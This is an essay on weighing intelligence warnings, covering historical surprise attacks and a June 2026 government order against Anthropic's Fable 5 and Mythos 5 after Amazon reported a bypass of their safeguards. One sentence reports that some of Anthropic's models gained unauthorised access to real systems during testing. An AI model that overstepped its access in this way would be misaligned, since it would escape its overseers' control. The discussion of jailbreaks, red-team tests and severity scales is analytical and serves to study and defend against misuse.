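| Steele reports | Unchecked chain | Who actually saw this, and has anyone asked him? |

In three of the four cases, someone close to the evidence already knew the report was weak. Navy analysts in the Philippines had read the supposed attack order as a message about refuelling, but they gave their report a low priority, and it went out two hours after the shooting stopped. Gordievsky's colleagues knew how little their own reports meant. FBI agents had heard Steele's main source describe his material as rumour. In the Al Jazeera case, outsiders found the problem by testing the method.

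These four notorious cases show that fixing one fault can make another worse, though they can't show how often weak reports lead to bad decisions. An agency that forwards every report avoids having to choose among them but overwhelms the reader, as the threat matrix did. An agency that forwards only the best reports saves the reader time but can repeat what NSA did in its chronology. Field officers who are asked for more signs of danger fill the gaps in the record with whatever they think headquarters wants.

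An agency can keep a summary short and still guard against selection by stating what it left out. NSA described the contents of its chronology as "representative samples". If NSA had stated that the chronology contained six of 59 relevant reports, and that omitted reports placed the suspected boats under tow, the senators who read it in 1968 would have known which reports to ask for.

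## Four warnings that were discounted

After a false alarm, officials may demand better evidence next time and so miss a real attack. The American historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined how this happens in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), her study of Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in December 1941. American officials had a great deal of evidence beforehand, including decoded Japanese diplomatic messages. Wohlstetter called the evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading evidence "noise". The noise included signs that Japan would attack the Soviet Union or Southeast Asia, and earlier false alarms in Hawaii. Each signal had several plausible explanations at the time, and the signals became easy to pick out only after the attack.

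### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea before dawn on 25 June 1950. American officials had been receiving warnings of an invasion since October 1946. The US Army's official history, reproduced in Korean War Online's *The Communist Challenge*, includes dozens of them, and by late 1949 such talk was almost routine among intelligence officers. Many of the reports went through Major General Charles Willoughby, General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence chief in Tokyo.

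| Date | Report | Official view |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1949 | Invasion in March or April | Willoughby: "such an act is unlikely" |
| 19 February 1950 | One agent says March, another June | Willoughby discounts both |
| 10 March | Invasion postponed to June | Willoughby, late March: no civil war this spring or summer |
| Mid-April | Moscow has ordered an attack | US embassy in Seoul, early May: little likelihood in the near future |
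| 10 May | South Korea's defence ministry warns publicly that troops are massing | CIA reports that spring describe the build-up but discount an invasion |
| 19 June | Civilians cleared from a strip along the border, a railway line closed to civilian freight, tanks moved forward | Forwarded as routine, with no conclusions drawn |

American officers considered this information unreliable because most of it came from South Koreans, according to Finnegan (2011), in *The Evolution of US Army HUMINT*. They had some grounds for suspicion. South Korea wanted American military help, and its president, Syngman Rhee, had spoken openly of attacking the North, as *Neglected Questions on the “Forgotten War”* (2011) records. A warning of invasion would have helped him even if it was false. Willoughby's staff considered South Korean intelligence politicised and childish, according to Azotea (2014), in *Operational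 Intelligence Failures of the Korean War*. Prejudice also played a part. The Army's history lists "a distrust of Oriental agents and sources" among the causes of the failure.

The warnings also came amid many routine reports and false alarms. Willoughby's small office in Seoul sent almost 1,200 reports in the year before the invasion, more than three a day. North Korea had rotated fully equipped units away from the border every year since 1947, so troop movements in spring were normal. According to a newspaper account in NSA's files, false alarms put the South Korean army on alert twice in May and once in June.

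MacArthur's headquarters ignored warnings from Donald Nichols, an American Air Force intelligence officer in Korea, according to The World (2017). But the invasion surprised the South Korean army as well. A day after it began, the United Nations Commission on Korea (1950) telegraphed that intelligence had given South Korean forces no reason to think an invasion was imminent. Many of their officers were away on weekend passes, and most divisions near the border had only one regiment in its defensive positions, according to Korean War Online.

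Analysts in Washington also had a theory that explained the warnings away. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) describes a CIA paper of 19 June that called North Korea a Soviet satellite with no initiative of its own. The analysts reasoned that only Moscow could order an invasion, that an invasion would be the prelude to a world war, and that Moscow wasn't ready for one. They were roughly right about Moscow's control, since North Korea's leader, Kim Il-sung, had sought and received Stalin's approval. But they were wrong to assume an invasion would lead to a world war, because Stalin was willing to approve a local one. As long as analysts believed both, evidence of tanks at the border could hardly change their minds.

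Thomas Patton, who had worked on the subject in the early 1950s, replied in *A Personal Perspective* (2002) that Rose's article was unbalanced and unjust to the analysts. The CIA's defenders can cite a 20 June report to President Truman that concluded North Korea could invade at any time. *The Korean War Controversy*, from the CIA, calls this kind of warning strategic and concedes that the agency gave no date or place. But a leader who has heard for years that an attack is possible, and is told only that again, has little reason to act that week.

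Discounting each of the early reports was reasonable. By June, however, the reports described farmers being cleared from their land and a railway being closed to civilian freight, which neither South Korean politics nor the annual rotation explained. Both measures burden a government, and neither is needed to move regiments about. Suppose an invasion had a 1 percent chance of coming in any given fortnight, and that these signs were 20 times as likely before an invasion as in an ordinary June. If the reports were true, the signs would have raised the probability to about 17 percent.

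The Americans could have checked these reports, but they had decided that Korea mattered little and had put almost nothing in place to do it. This left them dependent on informants they distrusted. Air Force planes over Korea flew routine mapping missions and took few pictures along the border. Listening posts had collected about 200 North Korean messages before the war, and one traffic analyst was working on them, according to NSA's *SIGINT and the Pusan Perimeter*. Azotea found that the code-breaking agency's only Korean linguist had taught himself the language and had no dictionary.

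A 17 percent chance of invasion would easily have justified a few reconnaissance flights and cancelling weekend leave, though not sending an American army. The Army's history therefore goes too far when it calls the argument academic on the grounds that the United States had no plan to resist an invasion, even one forecast to the day.

After the invasion, Willoughby said publicly that he had sent Washington a report naming June. The Army's intelligence chief in Washington, Major General Alexander Bolling, answered that Willoughby had left out his own conclusions, which discounted the report. An officer can claim to have been right whatever happens if he forwards every warning with a note saying he doesn't believe it. Investigators should therefore look at the judgment he attached to the report.

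### Cuba, 1962

The Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba in September 1962, but Cuban refugees and other sources had been reporting missiles there long before. Richard Lehman, a CIA officer who reviewed the agency's performance that November, counted 211 reports of missiles or related activity from before 1962. All were false or mistook something else for missiles. The problem got worse in the summer of 1962 because the Soviets began installing anti-aircraft missiles, which an untrained witness could easily confuse with larger ones.

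The CIA responded by sending such reports to its photographic interpreters and barring its analysts from publishing a claim about offensive missiles unless aerial photographs supported it. This was a good rule for sources who were numerous, sincere and usually wrong. Taking a photograph was a much smaller step than a military response, and what it showed did not depend on what the refugees hoped the United States would do.

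However, the 211 false reports showed only how often people reported missiles when there were none, not what they would report once missiles arrived. The reports changed in September. An informant in Havana described a convoy on 12 September carrying objects 65 to 70 feet long, about twice the length of the anti-aircraft missiles. Others described a guarded area near San Cristóbal, in the west. These details made the reports better evidence than the earlier ones and gave the photographers a place to look.

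The reports stayed unconfirmed for weeks because officials had no new photographs of the area. China had shot down a U-2 spy plane on 9 September, and officials in Washington feared a diplomatic row if Cuba did the same, so they kept the U-2s away from the anti-aircraft sites in western Cuba for more than a month. In *Blind over Cuba* (2012), David Barrett and Max Holland blame this gap largely on the administration's caution, though cloud also delayed some flights.

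A formal estimate of 19 September added to the doubt: it concluded that putting such missiles in Cuba would be inconsistent with Soviet practice. The CIA's director, John McCone, disagreed, arguing that the Soviets must have installed the anti-aircraft missiles to protect something important. He was right, but his argument was weaker than it looks now, because Cuba had beaten off an American-backed invasion the year before and had good reason to want air defences anyway.

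A U-2 finally photographed San Cristóbal on 14 October. Interpreters identified medium-range missiles the next day, and President Kennedy was told on the morning of the 16th. He and several of his advisers at first leaned toward an air strike. Because the photographs were conclusive and the Soviets did not know he had them, he could spend six days comparing his options in private. He chose a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October, and three days later his ambassador displayed the photographs at the United Nations. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

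If Kennedy had acted on a refugee's report in late September, he would have had nothing to show other governments and no exact targets. Waiting was also dangerous, because by 20 October the CIA was telling him that eight of the missiles could probably already be fired. Demanding photographs was sound, and so was doubting the reports from before September, but grounding the aeroplanes that took the photographs while still demanding them was a mistake.

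### Israel, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Until that morning Israel's military intelligence, under Major General Eli Zeira, had judged war unlikely. It assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis came to call this assumption "the Concept".

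The Concept came from excellent sources who had access to Egyptian thinking, and for some time it was true. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided on a smaller war. His troops would cross the Suez Canal and stay under the cover of their own anti-aircraft missiles, so they would not need the long-range bombers that the analysts kept watching for.

An alarm in the spring made them more confident. Several sources warned of an attack in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered months of costly preparations, known as Blue-White. Zeira said that war was unlikely, and no war came, so his colleagues trusted him more afterwards. It is hard to say how much more they should have trusted him, because Sadat may have intended to attack in the spring and put it off, and the Israelis could not have told a postponed attack from a false alarm.

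By early October Egypt and Syria had massed their armies at the front. King Hussein of Jordan had told Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were in position to attack. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence lieutenant in the south, wrote that Egypt's large military exercise might be cover for a real offensive, but his superior did not pass on his papers. Egypt had held such exercises before, so the massed troops alone were rather weak evidence. Then, on 4 and 5 October, the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. A routine exercise didn't explain this, just as it didn't explain the cleared farmland in Korea.

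On 5 October, military intelligence issued a long paper that described many of the signs of war along the canal but concluded that the probability of an Egyptian attack was low. According to the historian Uri Bar-Joseph in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), Zeira had also declined to switch on special listening devices in Egypt, while some of his superiors believed that the devices were on and had picked up nothing. If so, those superiors took the lack of intercepts as evidence against an attack when the devices were off.

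The warning that changed minds came from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's previous president and a secret source for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. He met Mossad's chief in London late on 5 October and said that war would begin towards sunset the next day. It began at about two in the afternoon. Marwan had given earlier warnings, including one in the spring, and no war had followed. Some Israelis, Zeira among them, later claimed that he was a double agent, which Mossad rejects. Israel's leaders took his October warning seriously, probably because the evacuation had already shaken them. Meir approved a large call-up on the morning of 6 October but refused to strike first because she didn't want Israel to be blamed for the war. The reservists needed a day or more to reach the front. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

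An official inquiry led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, issued its first report in April 1974. It blamed military intelligence for clinging to the Concept and explaining away the evidence against it. It also criticised Zeira for promising the army advance warning of a war, a promise on which its plans depended. The inquiry recommended removing Zeira and Elazar from their posts but cleared Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, of personal responsibility. Many Israelis thought this unfair, and Meir resigned within days.

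Doubting any single warning that autumn was understandable, but it was much less reasonable to decide what to do solely on the basis that the probability of war was "low". Israel depended on reservists, so mobilising late could be disastrous, while mobilising some of them for a week would have cost money and annoyed people. With those stakes, even a 10 percent chance of war was probably well above the threshold for acting. Elazar did put the regular army on its highest alert on 5 October, but he did not call up the reserves.

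After the war, military intelligence set up a small department to argue against its own assessments. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, a Talmudic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, described it in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Experienced officers criticise the division's papers and write their own arguing the opposite, which they can send directly to senior decision-makers. Junior analysts may also put dissenting views in writing. Kuperwasser approved of these arrangements, but he had helped to run them, and he did not report how often the dissenters changed an assessment or were right.

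### Israel, 2023

On 7 October 2023 several thousand gunmen led by the Palestinian group Hamas broke out of Gaza into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in The New York Times that November that Israeli officials had obtained the plan of attack more than a year earlier. The document, which the Israelis code-named Jericho Wall, was about 40 pages long. It described a barrage of rockets, drones that would knock out the cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing in large numbers on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. Hamas followed the plan closely. The document had given no date, however, and Israeli officers had thought the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities.

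In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that Hamas had just held a day-long exercise that matched the plan. She was junior in rank but had years of experience. A colonel praised her work but called the scenario imaginary. She replied that it was a plan for starting a war and that Hamas was training to carry it out.

Armed groups write many plans that they never use, so having a copy of Jericho Wall was fairly weak evidence of an attack in any particular month. The exercise was considerably better evidence, because the officers had set the plan aside thinking Hamas could not carry it out, and they now had reason at least to reopen that question. The army's inquiries, published in February 2025, found that commanders had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. They had prepared for raids at a handful of points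 on the border, but the attackers came through at dozens.

Several signals arrived the night before the attack, including dozens of phones in Gaza that began using Israeli SIM cards, which would work in Israel. Hamas members had activated such cards before without attacking, so officers could reasonably suspect another exercise. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, joined consultations before dawn, and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, sent a small team south in case of a limited raid. The commanders planned to discuss the matter again in the morning, but the attack began at 6:29.

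The SIM cards alone did not show that a war was about to begin. But the officers were choosing between doing almost nothing and waking the soldiers near the border, who would have lost a night's sleep. Even a 1 or 2 percent chance of war justified waking them. Some commanders reportedly worried that visible preparations would show Hamas how Israel was listening. That would have been a real loss, but a small one compared with the loss of a border town.

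In March 2025, Shin Bet's own inquiry acknowledged that the agency had seen versions of the Hamas plan in 2018 and 2022 and had not treated them as a practical threat. In November 2025, a panel of retired officers led by Sami Turgeman, which had reviewed the army's inquiries, found several inadequate and criticised the handling of Jericho Wall. The new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, then dismissed several former commanders from the reserves. The institutions were investigating themselves, and the army's inquiries did not examine the government's decisions.

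The devil's advocates seem to have done their job. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the department wrote papers in the weeks before the attack that questioned the belief that Hamas was deterred, but his readers did not change their minds.

### Betts and the limits of reform

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable, because the evidence before an attack is nearly always ambiguous and busy leaders interpret it in light of what they already believe. Every reform also creates new problems. If an agency issues warnings more readily, it raises more false alarms, and its readers stop listening. If it appoints a devil's advocate, readers know he is paid to disagree and may treat his objections as a ritual. Several competing agencies give leaders more views to consider, but also make it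 easier to find one they like. Betts thought reforms could bring marginal improvements, and that decision-makers made the worst mistakes more often than analysts did.

Wohlstetter's account fits Cuba up to September 1962 and fits Korea well, where the June reports were among hundreds of others. It explains less about the two Israeli cases. In 1973 the analysts had found the signals and listed many of them in one document. In 2023 they had the enemy's plan, and an analyst had matched it to an exercise. The problem in both cases was a belief about the enemy that could be reconciled with almost any new fact. Wohlstetter understood that expectations affect what people notice, but a reader who takes only "signals and noise" from her book might conclude that better filters would have been enough.

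Betts's argument is harder to test, because another failure will always be consistent with it. Israel's experience in 2023 supports his doubts about devil's advocates, although we can't tell from one failure in fifty years how many smaller errors the department prevented. Cuba is the best evidence that procedure can still help a great deal. The reports were nearly worthless individually, but once the aeroplanes flew, the photographic rule produced proof while Kennedy still had several choices.

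Betts also recommended what he called tolerance for disaster, by which he partly meant that governments should plan for warnings to fail sometimes. South Korea could have kept more than one regiment of each division in position at weekends. Israel could have stationed enough troops along its border with Gaza to cope if the fence and the cameras failed together. Both precautions would have limited the damage from an attack that nobody predicted, without requiring anyone to believe an informant.

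## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On a Thursday in June 2026, American officials heard that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a new AI model. By Friday night no customer anywhere could use the model. The officials moved much faster than the Israeli commanders who put off a decision until the morning in October 2023.

The model was Fable 5, made by the American company Anthropic. In April Anthropic had introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company thought it too dangerous for general release. It offered Mythos only to selected organisations, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June it released a newer model to trusted partners in the scheme as Mythos 5, and to the public, with much stronger safeguards, as Fable 5. Engineers call a method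 of getting round such safeguards a jailbreak, or bypass.

### From Amazon to the Commerce Department

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells officials that his researchers have found a bypass for Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic takes them offline for everyone |
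| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Amazon's researchers found the bypass while testing Fable 5, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the bypass to White House officials on a call arranged for another purpose. They urged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did the same day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. The order that followed covered only Anthropic's models. An official later explained that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos.

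*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's side who said the company was responding to a request from the administration for feedback. If officials were asking around for problems with Fable 5, they were likely to hear of one, serious or not, as Moscow did when it asked its officers for signs of war.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Their calls add little corroboration if the five companies had only heard about Amazon's finding. Anthropic understood that officials had received a single potential bypass. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that a separate security researcher had also claimed to have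 found one, so there may have been two independent claims.

On Friday morning Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials met to discuss the model. Three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that Amazon's findings had been "run past" the NSA, and that officials felt they had "proof". It isn't clear what they had proof of, because the NSA could have confirmed that the bypass worked without deciding whether it gave anyone a dangerous new ability. We Got This Covered, in a later retelling, wrote that the NSA had "verified" the findings, which is a stronger claim. The agency was also not a neutral judge, since it had reportedly been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

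Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had shut both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

The department did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* names a 2018 law as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Officials had often used this power for chip sales to China, but never so broadly.

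### What each side said

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the next day in a post summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found a bypass, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so they reluctantly issued the order. Sacks argued that a bypass to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

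The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months. The company wanted its Pentagon contract to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and telling federal agencies to stop using its models. Sacks denied that the dispute had influenced the order. But officials also had an interest in showing that Anthropic had left them no choice, because they had just forced a product with hundreds of millions of users offline.

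Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the order, it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It also said that the flaws found with the bypass were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials had called at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

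Anthropic published more detail on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including some from other companies, had found the same flaws. The first statement had not mentioned that, in one case, Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had a lot to lose, since it had filed to sell shares to the public and the order had removed its best products. But its central claim is unusually easy to check, because anyone with Amazon's report could run the same comparison on the models it named. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models. He was organising a letter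 against the order, so he wasn't neutral either.

The two sides agree that Amodei did not withdraw the models when officials asked, but they disagree about how fairly the officials asked. Officials described hours of pleading. A person close to Anthropic said that officials first asked to speak to Amodei around noon, that he was on the phone within 75 minutes, and that the company had offered other senior people in the meantime. Both sides gave their accounts from memory after the dispute had become public.

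A third account came from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a firm that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic had given her Amazon's report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. She judged that it showed ordinary defensive work and that the order would hurt the people who protect computer systems.

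Anthropic chose her, and she had spent years seeking exemptions from export controls for defensive security work, so her conclusion was fairly predictable. But she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and was publicly criticising the department. The administration called her a "radical Democrat", which did not address her description of the report.

Moussouris also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. By 30 June Anthropic had trained an automated filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. This showed that a fix was possible, contrary to her claim, but the filter also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming, making the model less useful for legitimate work, as she had warned.

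Anthropic added that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public has the centre's opinion only from Anthropic. Direct confirmation from the centre would be striking, because it belongs to the department that issued the order, and the old safeguards had alarmed officials. Lutnick's statement, as quoted by CNA, said that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but did not mention the quality of the original safeguards.

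Officials may have had another motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. His source was one unnamed person, and it was unclear which group officials suspected or on what evidence. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access during the talks about the bypass.

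The suspicion would explain two odd features of the order. Barring foreigners does little about a bypass that an American criminal could use just as well, and the order covered Mythos 5 although the alarm was about Fable 5's safeguards. But officials may also have chosen export controls because they were the quickest legal tool available, and written the order broadly to be safe.

### Senator Warner's statement

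On the day Jassy spoke to Bessent, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued at a Banking Committee hearing for mandatory tests of new AI models. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, and was summarizing what Rudd had told him about other people's work.

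The Economist quoted Warner accurately soon afterwards. The quotation then spread on social media, and it changed as it went.

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| Warner on 11 June: Mythos "broke into" the systems | He does not say who was using the model, or why |
| Social media around 20 June: the NSA confirms a breach | A senator's remark becomes an official confirmation, and a test becomes an attack |
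| *U.S. Export Controls on AI Models Escalate*: Mythos got into the systems on 11 June, a key trigger for the order | The date of the hearing becomes the date of the test, and the order acquires a new cause |

Shashank Joshi, the Economist's defence editor and the article's author, responded on 21 June that it would be a mistake to take the words literally, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. He wrote that he should have added caveats, and that the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. The word "surely" suggests that he was inferring this rather than reporting what the testers had told him.

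In a further update, quoted by a Hacker News user, Joshi wrote that an American official had told him Warner had misunderstood Rudd. According to the official, Rudd had used the phrase about hours and weeks, but to describe a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. On 23 June the Associated Press published another account, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The unnamed official said that Mythos had identified flaws within hours during a test with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

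The claim that Mythos found weaknesses quickly during a government test is therefore fairly well supported. People outside the government still don't know whether it broke into anything or how much the testers helped.

Some coverage tied the test to the order. A headline in the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* said the report shed "more light" on the ban. The connection is plausible, because an official who knew how Mythos had performed would have more reason to fear a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. The NSA was also involved in both episodes.

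But Sacks and the officials who explained the order to reporters cited the bypass rather than the test. Mythos 5 had been out for two days when Warner spoke, so the test probably used an earlier version. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that nobody had objected. If the test results were already known by then, they had not seemed alarming enough to stop the release. Warner himself criticised the order, saying such decisions needed a transparent, risk-based process.

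### Grading the claims

The author produced the Admiralty grades and figures that follow as an exercise, and they are not any agency's findings. Amazon's report and Warner's statement each contained a modest claim that was reasonably well supported and a more alarming one that was not, so each claim needs to be assessed separately.

| Claim | On 12 June | By 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard on Fable 5 | B2 | B1 |
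| The bypass gave users the hacking abilities of Mythos | C3 | C5 |
| Mythos broke into almost all classified systems within hours | C3 | C5 |
| Mythos found flaws in classified systems within hours | No separate report | F2 |

Amazon gets a B for the first claim because its researchers had direct access to the model and the skill to test it. Amazon had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so reporting the bypass could cost it money, but it also competes with Anthropic. Anthropic later confirmed the bypass against its own interest, which raises the claim to a 1.

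The second claim came mainly from officials interpreting Amazon's work, and they get a C. Warner also gets a C, because he had good access to Rudd but was repeating a technical matter from a conversation while arguing for a policy. The official who spoke to the Associated Press gets an F because readers can't judge someone they can't identify. By the end of June, information from Anthropic had contradicted one of the two alarming claims and information from unnamed officials had contradicted the other, so a careful grader might settle for a 4.

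The threshold for acting depends on the second claim, since a bypass that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. Suppose a serious bypass would cause 100 units of harm if left open, and the shutdown, which lasted about 18 days, would have prevented all of that harm but caused 10 units of its own. The order was then better than doing nothing if the chance of a serious bypass was above 10 percent.

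Researchers find narrow bypasses for every company's models, so suppose that only one reported bypass in 20 is serious, and that Amazon's chief executive was three times as likely to take a serious bypass to the treasury secretary as a minor one. The probability on 12 June that the reported bypass was serious would then have been 3 in 22, or about 14 percent, just enough to justify the order if the only alternative was to ignore the report.

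Officials could also have checked whether the bypass gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models. Suppose the check took three days, three days offline accounted for 2 of the 10 units of loss, and a serious bypass left open had a 10 percent chance of causing its harm in that time.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore the report | 13.6 |
| Shut the models down for 18 days | 10 |
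| Shut them down for three days, check, and restore them if the bypass is minor | 3.1 |
| Leave them running while checking, and shut them down if it is serious | 2.6 |

The last two are too close to rank using invented numbers. If an official had taken Warner's words literally and put the possible harm at 1,000, the expected loss would be about 15 if the models kept running during the check, but still 3.1 with a three-day shutdown. A short, provisional shutdown does well under either estimate, and its expected loss is less than a third of that from the shutdown that happened.

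### Prudence or overreaction

Someone defending the order could start with Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for the public, and only safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Two days after the release, a skilled and friendly company reported a way past those safeguards. The only people reassuring officials were the ones selling the product, and they declined to pause it even briefly. Officials could reverse the order, and did so within three weeks, but nobody could have undone a major cyberattack. Officials did not have Anthropic's published comparison on 12 June, so judging them by it would be hindsight.

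Later events don't justify the order either, though they may make the officials' worry look wise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing. This happened because someone had left a test environment connected to the internet, not because of a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, and none of the officials' explanations in June had mentioned that problem.

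The critics' best argument is that officials skipped an easy test. During the calls on 12 June, Anthropic told them that other models could do the same things. Officials had no reason to take the company's word for it, but government specialists could have checked. If the claim was true, attackers could get the same help elsewhere, and even shutting down Fable 5 completely would prevent almost none of the harm.

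The order was also broad, cutting off allies as well as adversaries. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, quoted in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, pointed out that it barred even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from their research. Vetted organisations lost a tool they were using to repair their software. According to Defense One (2026), the official who corrected Warner's account also said that the NSA's red teams had lost access to Mythos, although The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reported that the agency was still authorised to use it. Nearly 150 security specialists signed the letter that Stamos organised, but most had not read Amazon's report, so their signatures are better evidence that the order hurt defenders than that the bypass was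 weak.

According to CEPA, a policy institute, the administration increased the pressure each time Anthropic refused a request. Singling out one company does look suspicious, though later in June the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit a new model's release to vetted partners. Officials hostile to a company can still receive a sound warning about it, so their motives matter less than whether the evidence supported what they did.

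On the public evidence, asking for a short pause was reasonable, and Anthropic would have been wise to agree to one. The order was too broad, because a report about the safeguards on Fable 5 gave officials little reason to take Mythos 5 away from partners who already had access to its hacking abilities. Evidence that China had gained access to Mythos could change that judgment, but officials have published none.

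### A scale for the severity of bypasses

Part of the trouble on 12 June was that the two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of a bypass. Amodei called this one narrow, which officials took as an excuse. Anthropic has since proposed a scale that scores a bypass on four criteria, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
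|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It speeds up even experts significantly |
| Breadth | It helps only with narrow targets | One technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It needs much skilled effort and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

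The first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the bypass could become a practical danger. The scale therefore rates consequences, with no score for who reported the bypass, whether that person had tested it, or whether anyone else had reproduced it. An invented bypass could get the highest score on all four criteria. Officials would still need to grade the source and estimate the probability before using the score to judge the possible loss.

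In June, the scale would at least have focused everyone on capability gain. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's bypass scores low on that criterion. But a low score from Anthropic, whose product was at issue, would not have reassured officials much, so someone independent needs to apply the scale.

Measuring the gain against existing tools also has a drawback. The baseline rises each time a company releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, so a bypass that would have scored high the year before scores low. A low score makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw one model, because withdrawing it would achieve little. But if every company's safeguards were equally weak, every bypass could score low while the combined danger from all the models kept growing. Jassy had raised a similar concern with Bessent when he said he was worried about every company's leading models.

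## Reports about rival AI programmes and conduct inside AI companies

Outsiders find it much harder to settle claims about what an AI company owns, spends or intends than to settle Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in June. Three disputes since 2023, over a Chinese rival, a chief executive and a break-in by AI agents, show how much people established from the evidence they had. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own.

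### DeepSeek's chips, costs and data

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose cheap, capable models set off a fall in American technology shares in January 2025. That April a bipartisan committee of the US House of Representatives called the company a profound threat to national security. The committee's report compiled claims from competitors, security firms and the press, much as an intelligence summary does.

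| Claim | Who made it | Access and interest | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run cost $5.6 million | DeepSeek | Has all the records, and gains from looking efficient | Feasible, but nobody outside has audited it |
| DeepSeek used over 60,000 Nvidia chips, some perhaps obtained illegally | The committee; unnamed officials made related claims | Officials may have secret evidence, and want support for export controls | Open |
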